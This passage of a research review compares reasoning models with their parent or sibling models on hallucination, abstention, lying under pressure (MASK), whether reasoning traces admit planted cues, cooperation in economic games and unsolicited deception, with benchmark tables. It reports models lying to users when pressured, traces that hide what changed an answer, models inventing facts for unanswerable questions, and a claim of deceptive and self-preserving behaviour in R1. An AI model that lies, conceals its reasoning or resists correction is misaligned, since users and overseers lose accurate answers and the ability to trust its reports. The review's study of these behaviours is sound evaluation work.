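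OpenAI's own reasoning models show a similar pattern on PersonQA, the company's test of facts about people. According to the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, the older model o1 had an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 16%, o3 had 59% and 33%, and the smaller o4-mini had 36% and 48%. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 abstained on about 37%, o3 on 8% and o4-mini on 16%. So o3 gave more correct answers than o1, but about twice as many false ones. All three are reasoning models, and OpenAI has not disclosed which models they were trained from, so we can't tell from these figures what reasoning training changed.

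### Accuracy by training method

DeepSeek reported that R1 was more accurate than V3 on SimpleQA, which seemed to conflict with OpenAI's finding that o3 hallucinated more than o1. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, investigated whether the training method explains the difference. They tested models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions and 17,944 easier ones from TriviaQA, without documents to consult. Qwen3-32B judged the answers.

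In the table, each cell gives the comparison model's accuracy first and the reasoning model's second.

| Reasoning model | Comparison model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SFT, then RL** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | V3 (sibling) | 23.8%, 28.5% | 76.8%, 79.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself with reasoning off | 5.8%, 6.7% | 61.1%, 65.1% |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B (instruct) | 3.5%, 4.5% | 48.2%, 50.6% |
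| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Base parent | 8.4%, 9.0% | 68.1%, 70.8% |
| **RL only** | | | |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Base parent | 4.9%, 1.8% | 45.4%, 15.5% |
| DeepMath-Zero (7B) | Base parent | 5.3%, 5.9% | 54.5%, 34.4% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Base parent | 9.7%, 5.9% | 64.1%, 58.5% |
| **SFT only** | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Base parent | 5.1%, 5.2% | 64.3%, 58.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Base parent | 9.7%, 7.4% | 64.1%, 63.0% |
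| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Base parent | 7.2%, 3.9% | 63.2%, 47.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Instruct parent | 21.9%, 16.9% | 74.1%, 75.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | Base parent | 7.8%, 5.2% | 60.6%, 62.3% |

All four models that had SFT and then reinforcement learning did better than their comparison models, but the table includes the base parent of only one, GLM-4-Z1-32B. Its gain of 2.7 points on TriviaQA is more than five standard errors, while its gain of 0.6 points on SimpleQA could be due to chance. The Qwen3-32B comparison uses the same weights twice, so it measures the benefit of writing a reasoning trace rather than the effect of training.

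The table includes the model that each RL-only model was actually trained from, and all three RL-only models were less accurate than their parents on TriviaQA. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero answered almost two thirds fewer questions correctly. The distilled models lost less accuracy. Averaged over the two tests, every SFT-only model scored lower than its parent, by 0.4 points (Qwen3-14B) to 9.6 points (R1-Distill-Llama-8B).

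Yao and colleagues describe a drop in accuracy as an increase in hallucination, but they did not count abstentions separately. Some of the lost correct answers may have been replaced by "I don't know" or by no answer.

The prompts may also have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Base models need examples to answer in the right format, so Yao and colleagues gave them three, and gave the chat models the same ones to keep the comparison even. DeepSeek found that examples in the prompt consistently make R1 perform worse. The effect on R1 seems small here, since it scored 28.5% on SimpleQA against 30.1% in DeepSeek's own test, and V3 also scored about a point lower than in DeepSeek's test. The effect could be larger for a small RL-only model trained on only one prompt format.

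### Loops and mismatched answers

To find out why the RL-only and distilled models did worse, Yao and colleagues looked for two faults in the wrong answers. One is flaw repetition, where a model keeps rewording the same mistaken reasoning. When they asked DeepMath-Zero what a character in *House of the Dragon* had said about fear, it repeated an invented quotation until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. An accuracy test counts this as an error, although the user receives no false answer.

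The other fault is a final answer that doesn't match the trace. When asked who founded the jazz group the Red Hot Peppers, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B concluded in its trace that the founder was Freddie Keppard, then answered "Fred Hager". The answer key gives Keppard, though the group was Jelly Roll Morton's.

| Share of wrong answers with the fault | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
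|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (SFT, then RL) | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (RL only) | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen (SFT only) | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

The two Qwen2.5 base models that Yao and colleagues checked showed neither fault. However, the faults can't account for all of the 20.1 points DeepMath-Zero lost on TriviaQA. It got 65.6% of the questions wrong, and at most 19.0% of those wrong answers, or 12.5% of all the questions, had either fault. Even if it would have answered all of those questions correctly without the faults, they would explain only 12.5 points of the loss.

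Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and took the share of runs that gave the most common answer as the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model that gives the same answer eight times out of ten on many questions should be right on about 80% of them. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B but rose by 0.042 for DeepMath-Zero, 0.015 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 0.073 for Qwen3-14B. For the last three models, agreement between repeated answers became a worse guide to whether the answer was right.

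Yao and colleagues found that GLM-4-Z1-32B's weights had moved, on average, nearly 300 times as far from its base parent's as DeepMath-Zero's had from its own parent's, yet GLM gained accuracy and DeepMath-Zero lost a great deal. This counts against a simple link between how much a model's weights change and how much it forgets, which one might expect if training overwrote facts. However, weights in different model families may not be on the same scale.

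### DeepSeek's scores by stage

DeepSeek's results show that reinforcement learning without SFT does not always reduce factual accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for several intermediate checkpoints on SimpleQA and a Chinese counterpart.

| Checkpoint | How DeepSeek made it | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3-Base | Pretraining | 20.1% | Not reported |
| R1-Zero | RL on V3-Base | 30.3% | 66.4% |
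| R1-Dev1 | Small SFT set on V3-Base | 17.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Dev2 | First RL stage on Dev1 | 28.2% | 64.2% |
| R1-Dev3 | Large SFT set on V3-Base | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| R1 | Second RL stage on Dev3 | 30.1% | 63.7% |
| V3 | Separate fine-tuning and RL | 24.9% | 68.0% |

R1-Zero had the same kind of training as the RL-only models that Yao and colleagues tested, but it scored 10.2 points higher than its parent. After cold-start SFT, Dev1 scored 2.3 points lower than V3-Base, and reinforcement learning then added 10.4 points. The later stages followed the same pattern, with R1 scoring 5.2 points higher than Dev3.

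One plausible reason for the difference is model size. R1-Zero is about 20 times as large as the biggest of the other RL-only models. A larger model stores more facts, so it has more to retrieve during a long trace. But the projects also differed in training questions, training length and prompts, and nobody has varied these one at a time in the released models.

The Chinese scores follow a different pattern. The first reinforcement learning stage raised accuracy by 5.4 points, but the second lowered it by 3.2, and R1 finished below V3. DeepSeek also introduced rewards for helpfulness and safety in the second stage. If R1 learned to decline more of the Chinese questions, its accuracy would fall even if it made no new false statements. DeepSeek reports only the share of correct answers, so this can't be checked.

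### Tests of false statements

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, measured errors more directly and found that reasoning models hallucinated much more often across three benchmarks. They compared R1 with V3, QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and four R1-distilled models with instruct models of the same size and family.

The benchmarks measure different things. TruthfulQA contains questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and HalluQA is a similar benchmark in Chinese. For both, another language model judges whether the answers are truthful. In the part of HaluEval that Li and Ng used, the model is given a question with two candidate answers and must pick the correct one. A wrong choice counts as a hallucination, even though the model hasn't invented anything.

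R1 can therefore do better than V3 on TriviaQA and worse on these tests. TriviaQA rewards a model for recalling a fact, and a long trace gives it more chances to do so. When a model must reject a plausible falsehood, a long trace may also give it more chances to reach the false answer through faulty reasoning. Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 didn't, and they traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning steps. They did not examine the opposite cases, where reasoning helped R1 avoid an error that V3 made.

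The choice of comparison models also weakens the result, because Li and Ng compared the distilled models with related instruct models rather than with the models they were trained from. Some of the gap could therefore come from what the instruct models learned in their own fine-tuning. For the two smallest distilled models, which were trained from mathematics models, some could also come from what those mathematics models had already lost before DeepSeek used them.

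Summarization tests a different kind of factual error, because the model is given the facts and should add nothing. Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, reported in early 2025 that 14.3% of R1's summaries contained something the source text didn't support, compared with 3.9% of V3's. Vectara later found that many of R1's unsupported statements were harmless additions, such as true background that the source didn't mention. These additions still violate the instruction, but they shouldn't count as evidence that R1 believes or asserts more falsehoods. V3 is again a sibling of R1, so the gap could also reflect differences in their fine-tuning data.

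### Questions that have no answer

The most direct evidence on abstention comes from questions that a model should not answer definitively. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out information. For example, a user asks how much medicine to give a dog and states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. The team also made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by deleting everything except the final question from existing problems.

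A response counts as an abstention if it says that it doesn't know, expresses real uncertainty or points out what is missing. The main score is recall, which is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{questions that call for abstention}}$$

A model could get perfect recall by never answering, so the team also checked precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high.

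Two of the comparisons match reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B, with their instruct parents. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the reasoning models are supposed to be strongest. On those questions, s1.1 was more accurate than its parent when an answer existed, but when information was missing it often invented the missing details and solved the resulting problem.

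This loss can't come directly from a reward, because both models were made by supervised fine-tuning alone. But selection may still have contributed through the training data. DeepSeek's filter for correct answers would have rejected an abstention on a problem with a known answer, so its distilled model saw hundreds of thousands of examples in which long reasoning ended in a definite answer. The neglected safety data explanation also fits if applied to abstention instead of refusal, since the loss could come from too few examples of questions that have no answer. These comparisons can't show which explanation is right.

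Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B and has published checkpoints after each training stage, so the effect of reward training can be isolated. SFT and DPO raised abstention for most kinds of question, although SFT sharply lowered it for questions with missing background. The final stage, RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check, then lowered abstention overall. The 70B version gave consistent results. The drop after RLVR would be expected if the reward favors guessing, but it could also be forgetting, because that stage had no examples of appropriate abstention.

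The measurements have some weaknesses. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, matched human judgments on 88% of a sample, but the sample's answers came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, not from reasoning models. The judge also normally saw only the final answer. When it was also given the traces, it found more expressions of uncertainty but marked more responses to answerable questions as abstentions. This was especially a problem for s1.1, whose method encourages it to write "Wait" and recheck its work.

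Scoring the final response is right for a user who reads only the answer, but the traces suggest that the models often detect the problem and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable questions but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. When Kirichenko and colleagues added a system prompt describing the situations in which a model should not answer, both reasoning and instruct models abstained more, with little loss of precision. Models therefore keep at least part of their ability to abstain after reasoning training.

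### Whether longer reasoning makes it worse

If reasoning itself caused the drop in abstention, a model should abstain less when it reasons for longer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by cutting off s1.1's reasoning at limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). As the limit rose, accuracy rose too, while abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics questions with missing information and fell on another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed the same trend, but raising the reasoning setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

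A newer benchmark, *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), found the reverse for one model. It asked models about 62,411 terms and names that don't exist. Jung and Gonen made these by recombining parts of real ones, producing phrases such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Delta Air train crash", and removed any that appeared in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of text. Any response that treats a made-up term or name as real counts as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate is 1 minus the abstention rate.

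OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. When Jung and Gonen asked what an invented term meant, its hallucination rate fell from 54.8% to 41.0%. When they asked where the term came from, it fell from 72.7% to 43.9%.

These rates leave out responses in which the model was still reasoning when it reached the length limit. At the medium setting, it finished 80.5% of its responses about meaning but only 24.5% of those about place. The result for meaning survives even on the worst assumption. If every unfinished response would have been a hallucination, the medium rate would be

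$$0.805\times41.0\%+19.5\%\approx 52.5\%$$

which is still slightly below the low setting's 54.8%. The same calculation for place gives about 86%, well above the low setting's 72.7%, so that comparison could go either way. At the high setting, the model finished so few responses that Jung and Gonen reported no rates.

So more reasoning does not reliably make a model abstain less. Reasoning training could still do so, by teaching the model a habit of giving definite answers that it keeps however long it reasons.

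### Results from 2026

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, though their results for individual models support this less clearly. They asked four kinds of question (whether the thing exists, what it is, when it dates from and where it is from) about samples of invented terms and invented names. The last column below is the average of the eight rates.

| Model | "Does this term exist?" | "What does this term mean?" | Average of eight rates |
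|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6% | 10.9% | 7.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 8.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 71.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9.4% | 67.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low | 4.1% | 54.8% | 48.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium | 2.4% | 41.0% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3% | 33.2% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 26.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 16.2% |
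| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 21.4% |

The reasoning models R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-20B did much worse than the small Qwen and Llama models, but Gemma 3 12B, an instruct model from Google, did worst. Jung and Gonen did not test the models that the two reasoning models were trained from. They also found that the Qwen and Llama models with the lowest hallucination rates abstained more often on real, common concepts, so part of their advantage comes from general caution.

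Both reasoning models usually answered correctly when asked whether a term existed, but went wrong when the question assumed that it did. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 abstentions by hand and found that 11 included false information about something related.

Inventing facts was still common among 2026 models. Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash both had lower average rates than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 3.6 Flash was worse than 3.5 Flash on seven of the eight measures, and it explained 41.6% of the made-up terms as if they were real. These Gemini models can reason before answering, but Jung and Gonen had no versions without reasoning training to compare them with, so the 2026 results don't show whether reasoning training still makes the problem worse.

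## Lying, deception and the honesty of stated reasoning

A model lies, in the sense used here, when it states something that contradicts what it otherwise treats as true, so researchers have to measure both to find lies. For example, a model lies if it gives the right date for a battle in answer to a neutral question but a wrong date when a user would prefer it. If it gives the same wrong date whenever anyone asks, it has made an error, as with most of the hallucinations in the previous section.

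*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes and is meant to make someone accept it. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, so the paper's working definition of a belief is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it toward another one.

### Lying under pressure

MASK has 1,500 examples, each built around a checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

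1. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to assert something false. It may supply facts privately and encourage the model to tell the user a different story, or ask it to continue a draft that contains a falsehood.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same proposition three times, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief. Examples that supply the facts in the prompt skip this step.
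3. A judge model works out which version of the proposition each response asserts, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the belief.

Evasive answers don't count as lies, nor do cases where the model has no belief. When people labeled 150 examples, their final labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time.

The results cover V3 and R1, as well as the Qwen2.5 instruct model and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ-32B of the same size. The fourth column is what remains after subtracting honest answers and lies. Accuracy is the share of examples in which the model's belief is true.

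| Model | Honest | Lie | Evasive or no belief | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 25.7% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24.7% | 42.9% | 32.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 63.7% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 20.3% | 25.2% | 54.5% | 49.2% |

Both reasoning models lied less than their counterparts. R1's lying rate was 10.6 points lower than V3's, a gap of nearly six standard errors if the examples are independent. R1 also answered honestly more often, so it did not merely become more evasive.

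The Qwen result is harder to interpret. QwQ's lie rate was 18.7 points lower than the instruct model's, but its rate of honest answers was also 8.4 points lower, and more than half of its responses were evasive or came with no stable belief. Its low accuracy suggests that it often failed to give clear, consistent answers even to the neutral questions. Among examples where the model either lied or was honest, lies made up 60% for the instruct model and 55% for QwQ, a much smaller difference. The corresponding shares were 72% for V3 and 63% for R1.

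QwQ's advantage over the instruct model also shrank when Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. The rates were then 59.5% for the instruct model and 46.3% for QwQ. The researchers did not run this version on R1.

OpenAI's o3-mini, at its low reasoning setting, lied in 48.6% of examples, compared with 44.5% for GPT-4o and 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI has also not disclosed which model o3-mini was trained from, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training.

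MASK may miss some lies. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares MASK's labels with those of a judge that reads the whole transcript, and finds low agreement. In one case, a model speaking for a church with a rodent problem invented several facts, including that the church was already working with pest control. It did not lie about the fact MASK was checking, and MASK labeled the response non-deceptive. Missed lies matter less for comparing two models than for labeling single responses, provided they are about equally common in both models.

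The labelling method can still greatly change the measured deception rate. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), which uses a monitor to label responses, reports that R1 deceived in 64.1% and 60.9% of its MASK responses under two paired conditions, compared with the 42.9% that Ren and colleagues found. The two studies may have used different subsets or prompts, but the difference between their results is larger than the gap between R1 and V3. A fair comparison has to score both models the same way, as MASK did.

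### Whether writing a trace makes a model more honest

R1 differs from V3 both in its training and in writing a long trace before it answers. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of writing a trace without the difference in training. They gave instruct models dilemmas with an honest and a deceptive option. In one, a manager praises the user for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000.

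In one condition, Yuan and colleagues read the probabilities of the two options immediately after the dilemma. In the other, the model first wrote up to 64 sentences of reasoning. The models already favored honesty about 80% of the time without reasoning. Reasoning made Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models more likely to choose the honest option, and longer reasoning generally increased honesty further. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest with reasoning, though changing its reasoning level made almost no difference.

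The reasons in the trace don't seem to explain the whole effect. Yuan and colleagues cut Gemma's traces off just before the choice appeared, then asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict it. The predictions were about 97% accurate when the choice was honest but 53% accurate, roughly chance, when it was deceptive. Many traces listed the advantages of both options and then ended in a deceptive recommendation that could not be predicted from the earlier text.

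Yuan and colleagues suggest that deceptive answers are less stable than honest ones. Rewording the dilemma, sampling again or adding noise to the model's activations flipped deceptive answers more often. Some of this difference would appear in any test where one option is much more popular, because an unpopular choice is more likely to be a chance result. This effect doesn't explain why reasoning raised honesty overall.

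These experiments measure what a model recommends to someone else, but a model could recommend honesty and still lie when it had a task to complete. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) examines a programming reasoning model's own statements when its instructions conflicted with honesty. A system prompt that told the model to reason in set stages, including acknowledging what it knew and where its instructions conflicted, raised its honesty score from 44.8% to 56.8%. In about 98% of tasks, the conclusion in the model's reasoning trace matched the statement that followed, so when the model lied, the trace usually showed that it was going to.

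In *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that unrestricted reasoning appeared to make deception worse, the opposite of what Yuan and colleagues concluded. They first recorded a model's position under a neutral prompt, then gave it an outside goal and examined its trace and action together for inconsistency and deception. A trace gives such a test more text in which to find deception, so part of the increase may be deception that would have occurred anyway but gone undetected.

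### Whether the trace admits what changed the answer

A trace can also mislead by leaving out what led to the answer. Researchers test this by adding a cue to a question and checking the trace when the cue changes the model's answer. They call the trace faithful, in this limited sense, if it mentions the cue's influence.

In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and asked each one with and without a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. Both reasoning and non-reasoning models had to think step by step. When a model switched to the suggested answer, GPT-4o judged whether the model had acknowledged the cue's influence in its reasoning. Just repeating the professor's opinion did not count.

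| Cue | V3 admits it | R1 admits it |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 6.5% | 59.4% |
| Black square beside the suggested option | 0.8% | 25.2% |
| White square beside the suggested option | 2.3% | 22.2% |
| Long argument for the suggested option | 0.0% | 34.1% |
| Wrong answer among the worked examples | 0.0% | 25.4% |
| Answer inserted as if the model had given it | 0.0% | 6.4% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 0.0% | 0.0% |

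R1 admitted the influence more often than V3 for six of the seven cues. The professor cue changed R1's answer 18.7% of the time and V3's 15.3%, so R1 was not more resistant to that cue. A Gemini reasoning model and QwQ-32B-Preview also admitted the influence more often than the models they were compared with.

One objection is that a reasoning model mentions more of everything because it writes more. With the professor cue, R1's median response was about twice as long as V3's. Chua and Evans therefore also measured precision, the share of admissions in which the cue really had changed the answer. R1's precision was 63.0% for the professor cue, so more than a third of its admissions were false alarms. They combined this with the rate in the table, which is its recall, into a single score:

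$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

R1 scored 61.1% and V3 scored 12.2%. R1 would have scored 22.7% if it had credited the professor at the same rate but at random, so length alone doesn't explain the result.

V3 is R1's sibling, not its parent, and the comparison model for QwQ had 72 billion parameters rather than 32 billion. Chua and Evans also tested R1-Distill-Llama-70B, whose parent is known to be Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The distilled model acknowledged the professor cue 48% of the time, compared with 7.7% for its parent, so supervised fine-tuning on R1's reasoning was enough to produce a large gain without reinforcement learning. For the black square cue, the distilled model reached only 9%, compared with 1.6% for its parent.

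Chua and Evans suggest that preference training may teach instruct models to leave such influences out. A reward model that scores the whole response may give a confident argument a higher score than an admission that the professor's opinion decided the answer, whereas a program that checks only the final answer would score both the same. As a rough test, they had GPT-4o rate pairs of responses that gave the same answer. For the professor cue, it rated the version that did not admit the influence higher 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, with wide margins of error. GPT-4o was only a stand-in for the reward models that developers used. If they are right, selection did reduce a form of honesty, but it did so during the training of instruct models.

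*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two other studies of reasoning models. Feng and colleagues tested only cues in which someone suggests an answer, and found that R1, QwQ-32B and a Gemini reasoning model were substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of hint and found that R1 acknowledged using them 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%.

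Chua and Evans's 59% for R1 was its best result on any cue, and the two teams were answering different questions, so the figure does not contradict Chen and colleagues' 39%. R1's simple average over all seven cues was about 25%, compared with about 1% for V3. Reasoning models admit more of the influences that researchers plant than the instruct models they were compared with, but they still leave out most of them. Chen and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on outcomes improved faithfulness only modestly before the gains leveled off.

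Young then tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions, again with six kinds of hint. The share of hints they admitted ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The study has no instruct models for comparison, so it can't show what reasoning training changed. When Young scored the same cases with three classifiers, the overall rate varied by 12.9 points.

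Users who see only the final answer will rarely learn that a hint affected it. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models suppress what they have recognized, but the figures don't establish suppression, because a short answer leaves out most of a long trace anyway. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports a related result. When experimenters plant a reason in the trace itself, for example that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name, the reason shapes the output and the models don't disclose it.

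Failing to mention a cue is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a lie on MASK. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never names the hint, and warns that keyword checks can mislead when a model mentions a cue that had no influence. The large gap between R1 and V3 shows that their traces differ, but not that V3 was concealing something it could have reported.

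### Reports of deception by R1

Some of the most alarming claims about R1 come from demonstrations rather than paired tests. In early 2025, for example, Barkur and colleagues reported deceptive and self-preserving behavior in R1. A demonstration on one model can show that it behaves this way in a particular setup. To link the behavior to reasoning training, an experimenter would have to test V3 in the same setup, and preferably also a reasoning model and the exact model it was trained from.

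*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025) claims that explicit reasoning enables strategic deception, which it distinguishes from the accidental falsehoods of traditional models. The main sign it uses to identify this deception is an intentional mismatch between a model's reasoning and its output. Researchers can look for that mismatch only in models that write out their reasoning, so an instruct model that answers immediately could mislead just as often without ever meeting the paper's definition.

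*Confidently Deceptive* compares R1 with another DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash. Under the same two conditions, V4.1-Flash deceived in 31.0% and 26.3% of its MASK responses, less than half of R1's rates. V4.1-Flash belongs to a later generation and differs from R1 in far more than its reasoning training, so the comparison suggests that DeepSeek's later models lie less but doesn't show why.

There is much less paired evidence on deception than on refusal, where at least five teams compared the original R1 with V3 and two compared R1-Distill-Llama-70B with its true parent. The clearest paired results on lying under pressure are the two comparisons in MASK, but neither uses a confirmed parent. MASK tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which lied in 44.9% of examples, but not R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek trained from it. The little paired evidence on deception that exists favors the reasoning models.

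### Cooperation in economic games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) also tested cooperation, a related disposition, by having four pairs of models play games in which a player can gain at others' expense. In the dictator game, the model divides a sum between itself and another player. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the public goods game, four players decide whether to contribute to a pool, which is doubled and split equally among them. A player therefore gets back only half of its own contribution, although everyone gains if all contribute.

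Each cell gives the result without reasoning first and the result with reasoning second. There were 100 trials per model and game.

| Pair | Share given away | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to public goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 49.6%, 42.0% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 47.3%, 29.7% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 48.8%, 27.6% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
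| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41.0%, 32.1% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Cooperation fell in every comparison, though by very different amounts. V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so R1's rate could hardly be lower. Claude remained highly cooperative with thinking on. In three other games, where a player can pay to punish someone who has behaved unfairly, the OpenAI and Google reasoning models punished less, but the DeepSeek and Claude results were mixed.

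Writing a reasoning trace may be enough to cause this drop. When Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o to work through the public goods game in 15 steps, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%, not far above o1's 20%. GPT-4o's weights didn't change, so neither a training reward nor missing training data can explain the fall. The Claude comparison is also between two settings of one model.

In these games, the trace often leads a model to compare payoffs, which favor defection, whereas in Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas it leads the model toward the honest option. Defection also differs from deception, because a player who keeps its money has not told anyone anything false.

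Later work also suggests that reasoning doesn't always make models selfish. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models in 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 56.8% and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Anthropic's models fell between 69% and 72% and Google's between 8% and 57%, so the developer was a good predictor of cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) compares reasoning models with older ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 over 20 rounds, but that design can't separate the effect of reasoning from other changes between generations.

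### Ability and willingness to deceive

A model may deceive more often because it is more willing to, or because it is better at noticing when deception would help. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested this on 18 models without instructing them to deceive. In the main condition, a model chose between two actions in a competitive game, then sent the other player a message before that player moved. A trial counted as a misrepresentation if the message announced the action the model had not chosen.

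Taylor and Bergen then removed the benefit of lying. In one variant the players' interests coincided, in another all payoffs were zero, and in a third the other player had already moved, so the message could have no effect. Every model misrepresented its action in at least some conditions, and models generally did so more when doing so benefited them. Models that did better on two separate reasoning tests tended to misrepresent their actions more.

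This correlation is with reasoning ability, which also rises with model size and better data. The 18 models include two pairs that bear more directly on reasoning training: the Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen's 30B model, and Mistral Small 3.1 and Magistral, Mistral's reasoning model. But Taylor and Bergen base their conclusion on the overall trend. That trend could also appear without any change in willingness to deceive, because a model that can't work out when a false message would help has less reason to send one.

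*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tests models once with an instruction to deceive, which measures ability or obedience, and once with only an incentive, which measures willingness. Gemini 2.5 Flash often deceived when told to but did so much less often under an incentive alone, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro remained highly deceptive without any instruction. Training can change ability and willingness separately. Fine-tuning on responses selected for honesty reduced deception under an incentive, whereas fine-tuning on responses graded for deception made lies more successful without clearly making them more frequent. The training experiments were small and covered only a few open models.

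Other results also suggest that a model's tendency to deceive can differ from its ability to deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compares the MASK honesty scores of 12 models that process images with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty and about average as impostors, though the study does not claim that MASK predicts skill at deceiving. In *Four Bridges* (2026), a multi-agent game in which one player knows which room is deadly, the rate of deception ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, and from 6% to 90% among GPT models alone. These models are all recent and capable, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain most of that range.

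For R1 and V3, two studies together come closest to separating the ability to deceive from the willingness to do so. R1 wrote more persuasive phishing messages than V3 in Zhou and colleagues' tests, which suggests greater ability, and it lied less often on MASK, which suggests less willingness. The tasks are too different for this comparison to be conclusive. A proper test would run a reasoning model and its parent under two conditions, one with an instruction to deceive and one with only an incentive, and would record how often each model lied and how often the lies worked.

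## How the choice of parent model, judge and prompt changes the result

Some of the gaps between reasoning models and other models may be artifacts of the choice of comparison model, judge or prompt. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* that reasoning training does not preserve good behavior by default. They published scores for individual models as well as averages, so readers can redo most of their comparisons with different choices.

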